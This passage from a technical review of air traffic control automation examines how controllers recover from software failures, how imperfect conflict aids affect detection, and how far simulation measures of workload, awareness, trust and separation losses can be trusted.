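The group then designed a task they would be happy to delegate. An aircraft flying from Norway to Poland often can't take the most direct route at first because of restricted airspace, and the controller may have to keep checking the route for up to half an hour. DEMA would do this checking and report when the route was clear of restricted areas. The controller would then spend about ten seconds checking it for other traffic. The participants trusted DEMA to check for restricted areas but not for conflicts, even though it would use an existing tool for each.

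Lundberg and colleagues suggest that controllers' trust in an assistant may depend on their trust in the tools it uses. Controllers may also be more careful when a mistake could cause a loss of separation rather than a delay. The study had too few participants to show which explanation is right, and another five or six controllers might have set different limits for the assistant.

CODA, a project in the current SESAR research programme, sets the same limit on automation in advance. In *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant that may take over only non-critical tasks, while the controller alone separates aircraft and resolves conflicts. The assistant has three modes. In the first it only monitors and informs, in the second it recommends actions for the controller to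 confirm, and in the third it starts actions itself but the controller can veto them.

CODA's software would choose the mode based on the traffic, the number of tasks and an estimate of the controller's readiness, which could come from signals such as brain activity and heart rate. This could bring help before the controller asks for it. But if the most active mode comes on when the controller is busiest, they will have the least time to use the veto. Keeping CODA away from separation limits the damage an overlooked mistake could do. Veyrié and colleagues developed these rules in workshops with expert controllers, and their paper presents a design rather than performance measurements.

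### Examining software like a trainee controller

These projects mostly study how a person and software should work together. Project Bluebird, in the United Kingdom, has begun by testing whether the software can do the controller's job. Its partners are the University of Exeter, the Alan Turing Institute and NATS, which runs the country's en route control. They train and evaluate AI agents in a computer model of the country's airspace. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes the model.

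In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), Carvell, Thomas and colleagues test AI agents on the regulator-certified simulator course that trainee controllers have to pass. Expert instructors help judge the agents' performance. Researchers usually test such agents on traffic problems of their own design, which may be much simpler than real control.

Assessment by instructors is a more demanding test than counting resolved conflicts, because instructors can also object to a safe solution that no competent controller would choose. Familiar behaviour could also make an agent easier to work with. De Rooij and colleagues similarly recommend simple software that mimics controllers, because controllers are more likely to accept it and need less explanation of what it is doing.

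But the course was designed for people, and examiners can assume that a trainee who passes has abilities they never test, such as common sense about an odd request from a pilot. An agent that passes might lack those abilities. The instructors' task is also to watch the agent closely, whereas a controller sharing a sector with it would have their own flights to manage and might notice a mistake only when it affected one of them.

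## Trials of automation failure and controller recovery

A mistake by the software does no harm if somebody corrects it in time. In 1998, the National Research Council argued that the important safety consequences of a failure all depend on the "margin by which available time exceeds the recovery response time":

margin = time available − time needed to recover

If automation lets more aircraft into a sector, a failure leaves the controller less time to act before two of them get too close. A controller who has been watching the automation instead of controlling traffic, or whose skills have faded, also needs longer to act. The Council expected even highly reliable automation to fail eventually, because of software bugs, poor design or ageing hardware.

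### What a takeover involves

Suppose software is separating the traffic in a busy sector and misses a conflict. The controller has to get through six steps:

1. **Notice the failure.** An alarm or a frozen screen makes this easy. A missed conflict gives no signal, because the display looks just as it would if there were no conflict.
2. **Rebuild the picture.** The controller has to work out where the aircraft are going and which of the software's instructions they are still carrying out.
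3. **Find the most urgent conflict.** It may not be the one that first caught the controller's attention.
4. **Choose a manoeuvre.** It has to solve this conflict without causing another.
5. **Transmit it.** By voice, the controller can instruct only one aircraft at a time.
6. **Wait for the aircraft to respond.** The pilot has to acknowledge the instruction and begin the manoeuvre, and the aircraft then needs time to move far enough.

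According to the Council, recovery time varies with the individual, the help available from colleagues, the number of possible responses and how familiar the emergency procedures are. A radar associate who spots the conflict first could save the radar controller several seconds.

### Two minutes to a loss of separation

The following example is arithmetic, not a result from a trial. Two aircraft at the same altitude are flying straight at each other, each at 480 knots. Altitude rules normally prevent this, but an aircraft might level off at the wrong height, or software might put it there, as the 2007 version of Auto-Resolver could have done. The gap closes at 16 nautical miles a minute, so two minutes before they come within 5 miles of each other, the aircraft are

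5 + (2 × 16) = 37 nautical miles apart.

In NASA's 2012 design, TSAFE would send a new heading at this point. Suppose it fails to, and the controller has to act instead.

If one aircraft began turning immediately, a turn of about 16 degrees would be enough. But at this speed, an airliner banked at 25 degrees turns by only about 1 degree a second. If it starts turning less than about 47 seconds before the predicted loss of separation, it can't turn fast enough to stay 5 miles away. Allowing the pilot 15 seconds to acknowledge the instruction and start the turn, the controller has

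120 − 47 − 15 = 58 seconds

for the first five steps.

The table compares those 58 seconds with average times from the hour-long runs of NASA's 2015 experiment on conflict resolution. The second row adds the roughly 14 seconds that participants in the test of DLR's digital controller needed to find what had changed in a traffic picture.

| Situation | Average time to a clearance | Margin |
|---|---|---|
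| Software points out the conflict | 45 seconds | 13 seconds |
| The same, but the controller first has to find what has changed | 59 seconds | −1 second |
| Controller has found the conflict without help | 68 seconds, not counting the search | −10 seconds |

These times are only a rough guide. NASA's controllers usually had several minutes to spare and sometimes waited on purpose, so they would probably act faster in an emergency. On the other hand, they had no more than 22 aircraft to consider, and they knew that finding or resolving conflicts was their job.

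Response times also varied widely around the average. When the software pointed out the conflict, controllers issued 51 percent of clearances within 30 seconds, so the typical margin would be about 28 seconds, more than twice the margin based on the average. The slowest controllers would have no margin. The Council warned policy makers that models based on median response times can have very different implications from models based on the longest ones. The longest times matter more here because aircraft could still lose separation regularly even if most controllers recover in time.

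If both aircraft turned right, the turns could start as late as 30 seconds before the loss of separation. This would gain 17 seconds, although the controller would need some of that time to give a second instruction.

### Conflict aids that make mistakes

Researchers have tested the first and third steps by giving controllers an aid that is sometimes wrong. *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) describes two experiments with experienced, fully qualified controllers in simulated free flight. In the first experiment, a reliable aid improved the controllers' performance and reduced their workload. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and the controllers detected one particular conflict better without it.

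The second result is consistent with controllers searching less carefully once they have an aid. However, it depends on a single conflict, which may have been unusual, and Jamieson and Skraaning's later analysis of the study found no consistent effect. The result is a reason to worry about imperfect aids, but weak evidence of how much harm they do.

Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found a similar pattern in mixed traffic, where some aircraft manoeuvred freely and were no longer the controllers' responsibility. Controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with reliable automation than by hand, but their performance fell significantly when the automation was imperfect.

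Performance tended to be worse with an aid that missed conflicts than with one that raised false alarms, but the difference was marginal. A false alarm wastes time, but it directs the controller to a specific pair of aircraft to check and dismiss. After a miss, the controller has to find the conflict with no prompt. If the difference is real, designers who reduce false alarms by making an aid less sensitive could make takeovers harder.

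The controllers did react to the mistakes, feeling more confident about working without the automation when it was imperfect than when it was reliable. Their confidence may not have matched their performance, though, since controllers in the earlier monitoring experiments had been poor judges of their own decline.

### Can an imperfect aid still make traffic safer?

An aid can make controllers worse at finding the conflicts it misses and still reduce the total number missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a controller working by hand finds 90 of every 100 conflicts, and an aid finds 95. If the controller relies on the aid so heavily that they find only one of the other five, they and the aid still find 96 between them. In general, the aid improves detection if

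a + (1 − a) × r > h

where a is the share of conflicts the aid finds, r is the share of its misses that the controller catches, and h is the share the controller would find by hand. Experiments on imperfect aids mainly show that r can be low. They don't show that the whole system is worse, unless a is also low.

The aid could lead to more missed conflicts if planners use it to increase traffic. If conflicts grow with the square of the traffic, as the Ames team assumed in 2007, doubling the traffic turns those 100 conflicts into 400. Missing 4 percent of them means 16 missed conflicts, compared with 10 when the controller worked by hand. The controller would also tend to find the aid's misses late, when there is less time to recover.

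In the FAA review *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) combined 12 studies of imperfect automation and estimated that an aid improves performance if it is right more than about 65 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from 39 to 72 percent.

The threshold is also hard to apply to a conflict probe, because most pairs of aircraft never come close together. A probe might assess 1,000 pairs, of which 20 are real conflicts, and find 15, miss five and raise ten false alarms. It then classifies 985 pairs correctly, or 98.5 percent. If the 970 pairs it correctly ignored don't count, it is right in 15 of 30 cases, or 50 percent.

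Rein and colleagues had the same problem with the FAA's own probe. Its accuracy was above the confidence interval when they counted a large set of correctly ignored pairs, and below it when they counted none. Ignoring two aircraft that no controller would have worried about is weak evidence that a probe works well. They concluded that controllers would have to help decide which pairs belonged in the test.

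The 65 percent figure is weak evidence about rare, surprising failures. An earlier review by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, which reached a similar figure, included only studies in which people had experienced the automation's errors in training or at least knew it was imperfect. A controller whose software has worked perfectly for two years has much less reason to look for a mistake.

### NASA's off-nominal study

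The Ames team tested a different kind of failure, a conflict that appears too late for the main automation to handle. Homola, Mercer and colleagues (2009), in *Human/automation response strategies in tactical conflict situations*, describe a simulation with two and three times current traffic. Software handled all the routine tasks and the conflicts further ahead. Participants dealt with urgent conflicts, sometimes with TSAFE sending headings and sometimes without it. The researchers scripted two of these urgent conflicts to compare responses.

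| | With TSAFE | Without TSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Typical response | Add another manoeuvre to TSAFE's turn | Give one turn or one altitude change |
| Aircraft moved | More often both | More often only one |

Participants with TSAFE therefore didn't leave the conflict to the software. Adding a second manoeuvre can help, since moving both aircraft gains time, as in the head-on example. But the two manoeuvres have to be compatible. If TSAFE turned one of the head-on aircraft right and the controller turned the other left, both would move to the same side and could remain in conflict. Overlapping manoeuvres of this kind contributed to some of the losses of separation in the three-hour simulations the following year.

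Homola and colleagues concluded that the ground side needed final authority over TSAFE's manoeuvres, and that people needed to be aware of the immediate traffic to make safe decisions in the time available. These two needs are hard to meet together, because controllers can use a veto well only if they already understand the conflict.

The study is more useful for understanding how people respond to an urgent conflict than for estimating whether they could take over all of the automation's work. The rest of the automation was still working, so participants didn't have to take over handoffs, routine clearances or the search for less urgent conflicts while they dealt with the urgent one.

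### Keeping the controller ready

Designers can try to increase the margin by keeping controllers involved before anything fails. The Council recommended that when software suggests a single solution, controllers should carry it out by hand or by voice, to encourage them to review it. It also suggested considering adaptable automation, which lets users change how much the software does, to regulate workload, reduce complacency and maintain manual skills.

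Both ideas reduce capacity. The Ames study of mixed traffic found little room for extra aircraft as long as controllers gave every clearance by voice. If controllers have to take tasks back from the software to stay alert, planners can't count on it to do them all the time.

MINIMA, a SESAR-funded European project, set out to reduce the harm that monitoring does to attention, awareness and skill. CORDIS, the EU's research project database, lists its partners as DLR, the University of Bologna and the French aerospace research agency ONERA. The partners chose a highly automated arrival system in which aircraft follow planned paths with set times and a person handles automation failures.

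The team planned to identify tasks that either the controller or the software could do, develop ways to move those tasks between them during a shift and tools to direct the controller's attention, and then evaluate the competing designs. Controllers could stay in practice by taking tasks back, and the attention tools could help them find problems faster. But software can only direct attention to something it has detected, so these tools would not help with a conflict the system had missed.

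In *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg of Linköping University propose a design they later renamed the Reduced Autonomy Workspace. The software resolves conflicts while the controller makes longer-term plans and sets goals. When the software approaches the limit of what it is allowed or able to do, it requests the controller's input instead of handing over the whole situation.

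In their example, two aircraft are on course to pass less than 5 miles apart. The most efficient solution is to turn one slightly right, but this would take it closer to the next sector than the usual limit of 2.5 miles. The software could turn it left, which is longer, but the controller next door might agree to the right turn. Since the software can't negotiate that agreement, it works through four steps:

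1. It identifies that it needs help.
2. It decides whether to ask, when to ask and how to present the problem, based partly on what the controller is doing.
3. The controller considers the problem and responds.
4. The software carries out the solution.

The designers would decide in advance how much detail each request contains, so that requests are predictable, but the software would set the timing during operation. The controller might see only the choice between a longer route and a call to the next sector, without having to work out the headings. The request has to arrive early enough for the controller to answer before the aircraft reaches the last point where the turn will work.

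This design could preserve most of the margin. If the software alerted the controller eight minutes before a loss of separation, the two head-on aircraft would still be 133 miles apart. But the software has to detect that it can't handle the situation, so the design doesn't help when the software makes an error and still reports high confidence.

Nylin and colleagues ran the example in a real-time simulator, with scripted aircraft movements in place of the automation, and used it to model how the conversation should unfold. This tested whether the timing worked in theory, but did not measure whether controllers would answer in time or choose better solutions.

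### Skill loss and manual practice

Even a well-designed warning does little to help a controller who no longer knows how to resolve the conflict. The Council concluded that if automation performs most functions for long enough, controllers risk losing the skills to perform them manually and will probably react more slowly in emergencies that need those skills. It recommended regular training wherever recovery depends on those skills, and practice in any new skills emergencies would require.

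The simulations can't show how quickly controllers lose their manual skills, because NASA's participants spent only days with the automation after careers of controlling traffic by hand. Their takeovers probably represent the best case. A new controller who had always supervised software would have fewer manual skills to begin with, possibly too few to regain control of the traffic after a failure.

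Regular practice could shorten the time controllers need to choose and transmit a manoeuvre. It would help them less in noticing a silent failure, especially if they always know when a practice failure is coming. Working 18 aircraft by hand once a month would maintain basic skills, but it would not prepare controllers to take over 50.

Besides training, the Council recommended that designers make sure recovery does not depend on skills that are likely to degrade. In a highly automated sector, this could rule out relying on controllers to separate traffic by hand.

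### When nobody can take over by hand

A full manual takeover may be impossible at two or three times current traffic, even for a skilled and alert controller. Participants in the 2007 Ames study could not keep up at three times current traffic, although they had been in charge from the start and software found every conflict for them. A controller taking over after a failure would have a harder job and no time to prepare.

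One response is graceful degradation, in which a system loses its functions gradually and traffic falls to match what still works. Its weakness, as in AERA's version, is the traffic already in the sector when the failure occurs.

The 2007 scenario shows the difficulty. It had about 90 aircraft in two sectors, both worked by one participant, with a new conflict about every 25 seconds. Suppose that aircraft take ten minutes to cross the area, that all automatic conflict resolution stops, and that no new aircraft enter from that moment. The number remaining after t minutes is

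90 × (1 − t/10)

Traffic takes 6 minutes and 40 seconds to fall to 30, the current level for the two sectors. If conflicts fall with the square of the traffic, about eight arise during that time, four of them in the first two minutes. Resolving those four takes three minutes at 45 seconds each, so the controller is a minute behind by the end of the first two minutes. This estimate assumes that software still points out every conflict, and it ignores conflicts that were already waiting when the failure occurred.

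The backup therefore has to be another automatic layer that can keep aircraft apart while the traffic thins out. TSAFE was meant to be that layer, but it would need to keep working when the main system fails. If both layers used the same wrong altitude for an aircraft, both could miss the same conflict.

Suppose each of two layers misses 1 percent of conflicts. If their misses are independent, both miss only one conflict in 10,000. But if one in ten of the first layer's misses comes from bad data that also makes the second layer miss, both miss about 11 in 10,000. Using different methods can reduce these shared misses. Rein and colleagues explain that the FAA's existing Conflict Alert projects aircraft two or three minutes ahead from their current speed and heading, while the conflict probe also uses flight plans. A wrong flight plan could therefore mislead the probe without affecting the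 alert, but a wrong radar position could affect both.

The second layer would also have to keep aircraft separated for the nearly seven minutes needed to thin the traffic in this example. TSAFE's headings are meant to keep aircraft clear for only a few minutes, and in the 2010 simulations, new conflicts sometimes followed its turns. A usable backup would need to keep resolving those conflicts, or return aircraft to safe routes, while the controller stopped new arrivals and handled the few flights that most needed a person.

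## How far the measurements and simulations can be trusted

Evidence on whether a controller and a backup system could keep aircraft apart for seven minutes after a failure comes mostly from simulations that record response times, ratings of workload and awareness, and losses of separation. In NASA's 2012 experiment, the most automated stage had excellent ratings and few losses of separation. But the ratings are the opinions of five people with a day's training, and the losses were counted over the equivalent of less than 20 hours in one sector.

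### Workload ratings

Researchers can't observe mental workload directly, so they usually ask controllers to rate it. In the Air Traffic Workload Input Technique (ATWIT), a keypad prompts controllers at regular intervals to press a number. In 2012, Mercer and colleagues used it to collect ratings every three minutes, from 1 (low workload) to 6 (high). Instantaneous Self-Assessment (ISA), which European researchers often use, is similar but has five levels.

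These ratings track workload through a run, but averaging them can hide a short period of high workload. A 40-minute run has 13 ratings, one every three minutes. If twelve of them are 2 and one is 6, the average is only 2.3, even though the controller reached the top of the scale. The highest rating is often more useful than the average. In the most automated stage, no controller gave a rating above 3, which is better evidence of low workload than the average of just under 2.

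NASA's Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) collects ratings after the run. Participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. In the full version, they also go through the scales in pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. Six scales make 15 pairs, so if a scale with rating r wins w comparisons, the overall score is the sum over all six scales

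workload = Σ(w × r) / 15

The separate ratings help designers, because a controller who is short of time needs different help from one who is frustrated with a menu. But ratings given after a run depend on memory, and a controller who has just had a loss of separation may remember the whole run as harder than it was. The two kinds of rating can also disagree, as they did in the FAA's Jacksonville experiment.

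Low workload does not reliably indicate high awareness. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, found that awareness fell by about 20 percent as workload rose in a task with unmanned vehicles. But in Willems and Truitt's experiment, controllers who only monitored busy traffic reported less workload and were also less aware. Awareness can apparently fall when people have too much or too little to do, so researchers need to measure it separately from workload.

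### How self-rated awareness can rise while knowledge falls

The easiest way to measure awareness is to ask controllers how aware they were. Jeannot, Kelly and Thompson (2003), in *The Development of Situation Awareness Measures in ATM Systems*, reviewed nine measures for Eurocontrol, including the Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART) that NASA used in 2012. After a run, participants rate three things from 1 to 7: how well they understood the situation (U), how much it demanded of their attention (D), and how much attention they had available (S). The score is

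awareness = U − (D − S)

and runs from −5 to 13. Only one of the three ratings is about understanding, so the score can go up when understanding goes down. Here is an invented example:

| | By hand | With automation |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 5 | 4 |
| Demand on attention | 6 | 2 |
| Attention available | 4 | 5 |
| SART score | 3 | 7 |

The controller understands less with automation, but the score more than doubles because the work is easier. The rating for understanding can also be misleading, because a controller who has overlooked a conflict doesn't know that anything is missing and may honestly report a better grasp of the traffic while detecting fewer conflicts.

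In 2012, the average score rose from 4.9 in the first stage to 10.9 in the fourth. A four-point fall in demand and a two-point rise in available attention would produce this change with no improvement in understanding. Mercer and colleagues report only the combined score, so readers can't rule this out. The rise is good evidence that controllers felt comfortable, but not that they knew more about the traffic.

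### Testing what controllers know

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), devised by Mica Endsley, tests knowledge directly. Researchers freeze the simulation, blank the screen and ask controllers to map the aircraft and answer questions, as in the Jacksonville experiment. An unanswered question counts as wrong.

Asking controllers to recall the traffic on a map exposes gaps they haven't noticed, but it treats every aircraft as equally important. Suppose one controller remembers 18 of 20 aircraft and forgets the two that are converging, while another remembers only 12 but includes that pair. The first scores 90 percent and the second 60 percent, although the second is much better prepared to prevent a loss of separation. Jeannot and colleagues point out that controllers unconsciously simplify the traffic in their heads to make it easier to work. Researchers in Berlin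 tried to allow for this with a variant called SALSA, in which an expert watches a replay and decides which facts mattered. SALSA could involve stopping the simulation 13 times in 45 minutes, which hardly resembles normal work.

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), controllers answer timed questions by telephone while the display stays on, as they did in Willems and Truitt's study. The time taken to pick up the telephone indicates workload, and the time taken to answer correctly indicates awareness. The premise is that knowing where to find a fact matters more to a controller than memorising it. In a 1998 study, experts answered faster than people with some experience, who answered faster than novices, and the differences were larger for questions about the future.

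Busy controllers may be slow to answer an experimenter's questions even when they know the traffic well. The questions can also improve controllers' performance. If asked whether two aircraft will come into conflict, a controller will probably check them, and may find a conflict they would otherwise have missed. Researchers should therefore leave out the pairs they asked about when they count the conflicts controllers detected.

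The evidence on which method works best is mixed. Jeannot and colleagues cite an air traffic control simulation from 2000 in which SAGAT did no better than SART or questions similar to SPAM's, and in which SART scores did not change when the display did. They advised against using either SAGAT or SART in Eurocontrol's simulations. However, *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews from several fields, suggests SAGAT as current best practice. It found limited evidence for most of the 38 measures it identified. SAGAT was difficult to use but had some of the best evidence of validity. Either SAGAT or SPAM would have made the 2012 awareness results much more convincing.

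Researchers also can't easily write the questions in advance for large simulations. If a controller in one sector changes an aircraft's altitude, a conflict planned for the next sector may never happen. Jeannot and colleagues designed a version of SPAM for this, called SASHA On-Line. An experienced controller watches a copy of the participant's screen and makes up questions as the traffic develops. This observer then rates how important each question was, whether the answer was right, and whether it came too slowly or suspiciously fast. Questions can cover the automation as well as the traffic, for example which of two conflicts on a list is more critical.

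The observer asks at most one question every five minutes to avoid disrupting the work. That allows about eight questions in a 40-minute run, or 240 if five controllers each work six runs. Most of the questions would be about ordinary traffic, so the method would still reveal little about rare lapses.

SASHA also has a post-run questionnaire based on signs that controllers recognise in their own work. One instructor defined awareness as "what you need to know not to be surprised", and others said that a controller who is losing the picture checks the same information repeatedly or forgets to transfer aircraft. Neither part of SASHA measures what a team knows collectively. In a two-person sector, one controller may have noticed a conflict that the other missed, or each may wrongly believe that the other is dealing with it.

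### Trust and acceptance

At the same time, Eurocontrol developed a trust questionnaire, the SHAPE ATM Trust Index (SATI). Goillau, Kelly and colleagues (2003) describe it in *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* and define trust as how far someone is willing to act on a tool's information, advice and decisions. Participants rated their overall trust from 0 to 100 percent, then rated qualities such as the tool's reliability and how well they understood it.

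In one simulation, 78 percent of controllers agreed that they either trusted automation or didn't, and the same share said they had varying degrees of confidence in it. Just over half could name a minimum level of reliability for using a tool, and they put it between 99.95 and 100 percent. Controllers' answers for how often a tool could acceptably fail were never or once in 100,000 interactions. The percentages are consistent with a group of only nine people, so they show how controllers talk about trust better than they show what the profession would accept.

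A high trust score is desirable only if the software is reliable. Suppose a tool proposes 100 resolutions, 90 sound and ten unsound. One controller accepts 90 with little checking, including nine unsound ones. Another accepts 80, all sound, and rejects the ten unsound ones along with ten sound ones. The first controller's acceptance rate matches the tool's reliability, but the second controller's trust is better calibrated because it depends on whether each proposal is sound. To measure calibration, researchers have to know which proposals were unsound and include enough of them in the trial.

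To measure trust, researchers also have to look at why controllers reject advice. In 2012, controllers rated their confidence in Auto-Resolver's solutions at 5.5 out of 7 but rejected 54 percent of them, often when accepting would have meant extra work. The rejection rate alone would have understated their trust.

No controller can learn from a short trial whether a tool fails less than once in 100,000 interactions. Supporting that claim with 95 percent confidence would take about 300,000 interactions without a failure, and controllers asked Auto-Resolver for help only 354 times in the third stage. Their confidence in the tool must have come mostly from its ordinary behaviour and from what the researchers told them. Neville Moray, a psychologist who advised on SATI, suggested asking controllers how many failures they had seen in the past month, to check whether their standards reflected experience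 or wishful thinking.

The controllers who helped develop SATI also thought some questions would get polite answers. They were reluctant to rate their trust in colleagues, and said it was policy always to be polite to the people who play the pilots. Goillau and colleagues could not compare the trust scores with objective performance measures, because one simulation had too few controllers and the other had technical problems.

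The Controller Acceptance Rating Scale (CARS) covers the operation as a whole. Controllers answer a series of yes-or-no questions about whether it was safe, adequate, satisfactory and acceptable, and the answers lead to a score out of 10. As with workload, the average can mislead. The third stage in 2012 averaged 6.75, but 40 percent of the scores included a judgment that the operation was unsafe. The share of unsafe judgments is a better description than the average, which can make an operation that is excellent in some runs and unsafe in others look moderately acceptable.

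### Five controllers, one team and one order

The roughly 390 workload ratings in each stage of the 2012 experiment came from only five controllers, so one controller who habitually gave low numbers would account for about 78 low ratings. Mercer and colleagues report a test statistic of 55.08 for the difference in workload between stages. If this came from Friedman's test, the usual method for comparing ranked scores from the same people under four conditions, the highest possible value with five people would be 15. The analysis therefore probably treated each run, or each rating, as if it came from a different person. The drop in workload was probably real, since the traffic had doubled and nobody rated the work above 3. But it is less certain than the statistics suggest that other controllers would respond the same way.

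For losses of separation, the five controllers amount to a sample of one team. They worked adjoining sectors at the same time, so a late decision in one sector could cause trouble in the next.

Because there was only one team, the stages were also run in only one order. By the fourth stage, the controllers had spent six days in the same airspace with similar displays, and this practice may account for some of the improvement. NASA would have needed at least four teams, or 20 radar controllers, for each stage to come first, second, third and fourth equally often. Practice is less likely to explain the poor results of the third stage. Controllers had more practice by then than in the second stage, so they should have done better if practice were the main influence.

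The participants may also differ from the people who would use the system. Front-line managers and retired controllers know the job well, but they may be out of practice, and retired controllers have no job to lose to automation. Eurocontrol's programme listed age among seven factors likely to affect whether automation succeeds. The National Research Council reported large differences between countries in attitudes to automation and reliance on it, so results from Cleveland might not hold in Maastricht. A trial that follows a day's training shows how people respond to an unfamiliar tool, but how they behave after using it for a year is often more important.

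### Developers who test their own concepts

NASA's Ames centre developed the ground automation it tested, and Langley did the same for self-separation. Wing and colleagues explain that each laboratory had made its simulation most realistic where its concept changed the most. Ames therefore had detailed controller workstations and Langley had detailed cockpits. This is a sensible way to develop a product, but it makes weaknesses on the less realistic side easier to miss.

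Developers also make choices that affect the safety count. In 2012, the team used a lenient definition of a loss of separation, ignored the first five minutes of each run and discounted nearly half of the losses it recorded. Each choice may have had a good reason, and the team did publish the third stage's bad results. Still, the count would be more credible if someone outside the project had set the rules in advance and applied them without knowing which stage each loss came from.

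### Simulated pilots and simulated danger

In 2012, ten airline pilots flew eight single-aircraft simulators, while ten general aviation and corporate pilots operated stations that each controlled several aircraft. One person speaking for many aircraft can't reproduce how separate crews interrupt each other, mishear clearances or object to them. This matters because pilots in the ERASMUS cockpit trials often refused the larger speed reductions.

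Unrealistic simulated pilots can also bias a comparison between two systems. If they answer the radio unusually quickly, this mainly helps controllers who work by voice. The automated stage would gain less because software sent its clearances by data link, so the simulation would make automation look less useful than it is.

Controllers may rely on tools in a simulator that they would refuse to depend on at work, because nobody dies in a simulator. Controllers in a study by Goillau and colleagues raised this concern, and one pointed out that after an accident, a judge would ask why controllers had used a tool they didn't trust. Moray disagreed that simulators change behavior in this way, because he had found no difference in how British military fighter controllers worked in the simulator and with real aircraft. His evidence is about how those controllers did their job, and it may not apply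 to a new tool whose failures controllers have never had to answer for.

### The first surprise

Another weakness of failure experiments is that participants usually suspect something will go wrong. The National Research Council recommended research on how to estimate response times in real operations from those measured under these conditions. Researchers could hide the failure among many normal runs, but each participant can be surprised only once, because afterward they will be looking for the next failure.

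This makes good data very scarce. If n controllers each face one surprise failure and all of them recover, the share of controllers who might not recover could still, with 95 percent confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Controllers tested, all of whom recover | Share who might still fail |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 18 | 15% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 299 | 1% |

So even if every controller in a team the size of NASA's succeeded, the result would be compatible with nearly half of all controllers failing. This calculation also assumes that the participants resemble the wider workforce and that controllers respond to a surprise after a few days with the automation as they would after two years of flawless service. The second assumption is probably too favorable to the automation.

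### What 20 hours without an event would show

Each stage of the 2012 experiment had six 40-minute runs in five sectors, or

6 × (40/60) × 5 = 20 sector-hours

Suppose a stage had passed without a single loss of separation. If losses occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). This chance falls to 5 percent when λT is about 3, so the most that 20 sector-hours could show, with 95 percent confidence, is that the rate is below

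3 / 20 = 0.15 per sector-hour

At that rate, a sector open around the clock would have between three and four losses of separation a day.

Mercer and colleagues excluded the first five minutes of each run, leaving only 17.5 sector-hours, which raises the limit to 0.17 per sector-hour. The fourth stage also had two losses, and if both count, the limit is 0.36 per sector-hour. These limits apply only to the first 40 minutes of work.

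Regulators and air traffic authorities set safety targets for accidents, usually per flight or per flight hour. If a busy automated sector holds 30 aircraft on average, the 17.5 sector-hours represent 525 flight hours. Showing directly that the system meets a hypothetical target of one accident in 100 million flight hours would take 300 million flight hours without an accident. That is 10 million sector-hours, or almost 230 years on a five-sector simulator running day and night.

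Losses of separation are much more common than accidents, so a test that counts them can be shorter. If one loss in 10,000 led to an accident (another invented number), the target would allow one loss every 10,000 flight hours. Researchers would then need 30,000 flight hours without a loss. That is 1,000 sector-hours, or 200 hours of simulation with five sectors, which would be expensive but possible.

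The figure of one in 10,000 may not hold under higher automation. Today, when two aircraft come within 5 miles of each other, a controller has often noticed them and is already turning them. If software has missed the conflict and nobody is watching, the aircraft may continue towards each other. Automation could therefore reduce the number of losses of separation while making each one more dangerous. The National Research Council called for models that predict collisions from the number and type of losses and near-collisions, because a count alone is not enough.

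The same problems occur outside NASA. DLR's 2026 announcement about its digital controller didn't include the number of hours, so readers can't work out even a rough limit on the rate of losses.

### What simulations are good at finding

A single failure can reveal a fault, but a trial can have hundreds of successes and still miss one. A fault that causes trouble once every five sector-hours on average has a 97 percent chance of appearing in 17.5 sector-hours. For a fault that causes trouble once every 1,000 sector-hours, the chance is less than 2 percent.

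Simulations are very good for finding common design faults. The 2010 trials showed that TSAFE's turns could lead to new conflicts. In the comparison with self-separation, both laboratories found that their software detected some conflicts too late. A developer could have suspected these problems beforehand, but the trials showed how often they arose in the simulated traffic and how controllers and pilots responded.

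Gross overload is also easy to recognise. Participants in the 2007 study could not keep up when they worked three times the usual traffic by hand, and this would have been unacceptable under any rating scale or definition of a loss of separation. Simulation can also establish whether a procedure is workable, such as whether a controller can block a message in the time allowed.

Comparisons between two systems are often more reliable than absolute rates, because the same people can work similar traffic under both, and some of the simulator's defects affect both equally. But the conditions should differ in only one respect if the comparison is to show the effect of a single change. In the 2012 trial, several things changed at once between stages, so the results compare four combinations of conditions and can't separate the effects of individual changes.

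### Evidence from outside the simulator

Modelling can combine evidence about events too rare to simulate in full. A very simple model has three numbers: how often the software misses a conflict (m), what share of these misses nobody corrects before separation is lost (f), and what share of the resulting losses ends in an accident (c). Then

accident rate = m × f × c

The model can't be more reliable than its estimate of how people respond. If the software misses one conflict every 500 flight hours, people fail to correct 5 percent of these, and one in 10,000 of the resulting losses of separation ends in an accident, the accident rate is one in 100 million flight hours. That equals the invented target. But an experiment in which all five controllers recovered would be compatible with a failure share of 45 percent, which would make the accident rate nine times the target.

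The three numbers can also depend on each other. A wrong altitude might cause the software to miss a conflict and also mislead the controller who should catch it. The National Research Council recommended looking for such cases with fault trees, which trace the combinations of failures that could lead to an accident, and paying particular attention to situations where people or systems that have to coordinate receive contradictory information. It also recommended using human-in-the-loop data in the models. Project Bluebird's computer model of UK airspace, published in 2026, may help with the part of this work that concerns software, but simulations with AI agents can't measure how long a surprised controller takes to respond.

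In shadow operation, the software receives live traffic data and works out what it would do, but sends nothing to the aircraft, and controllers work as usual. Running 20 sectors this way for a year would give 175,200 sector-hours, about 10,000 times as many as were counted in one stage of the 2012 experiment. The software would also encounter real winds, incorrect flight plans and aircraft that climb more slowly than expected, so shadow operation is a much better way to estimate how often it misses conflicts.

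Shadow operation can't show what would have happened if the software had been in charge. If a controller turns an aircraft nine minutes before a predicted loss of separation, the trial can't test the solution the software would have used at eight minutes. Researchers can simulate what would have followed, but they have to assume how pilots and other aircraft would have responded. Shadow operation also can't show how controllers would supervise the software, since they are still doing the job themselves.

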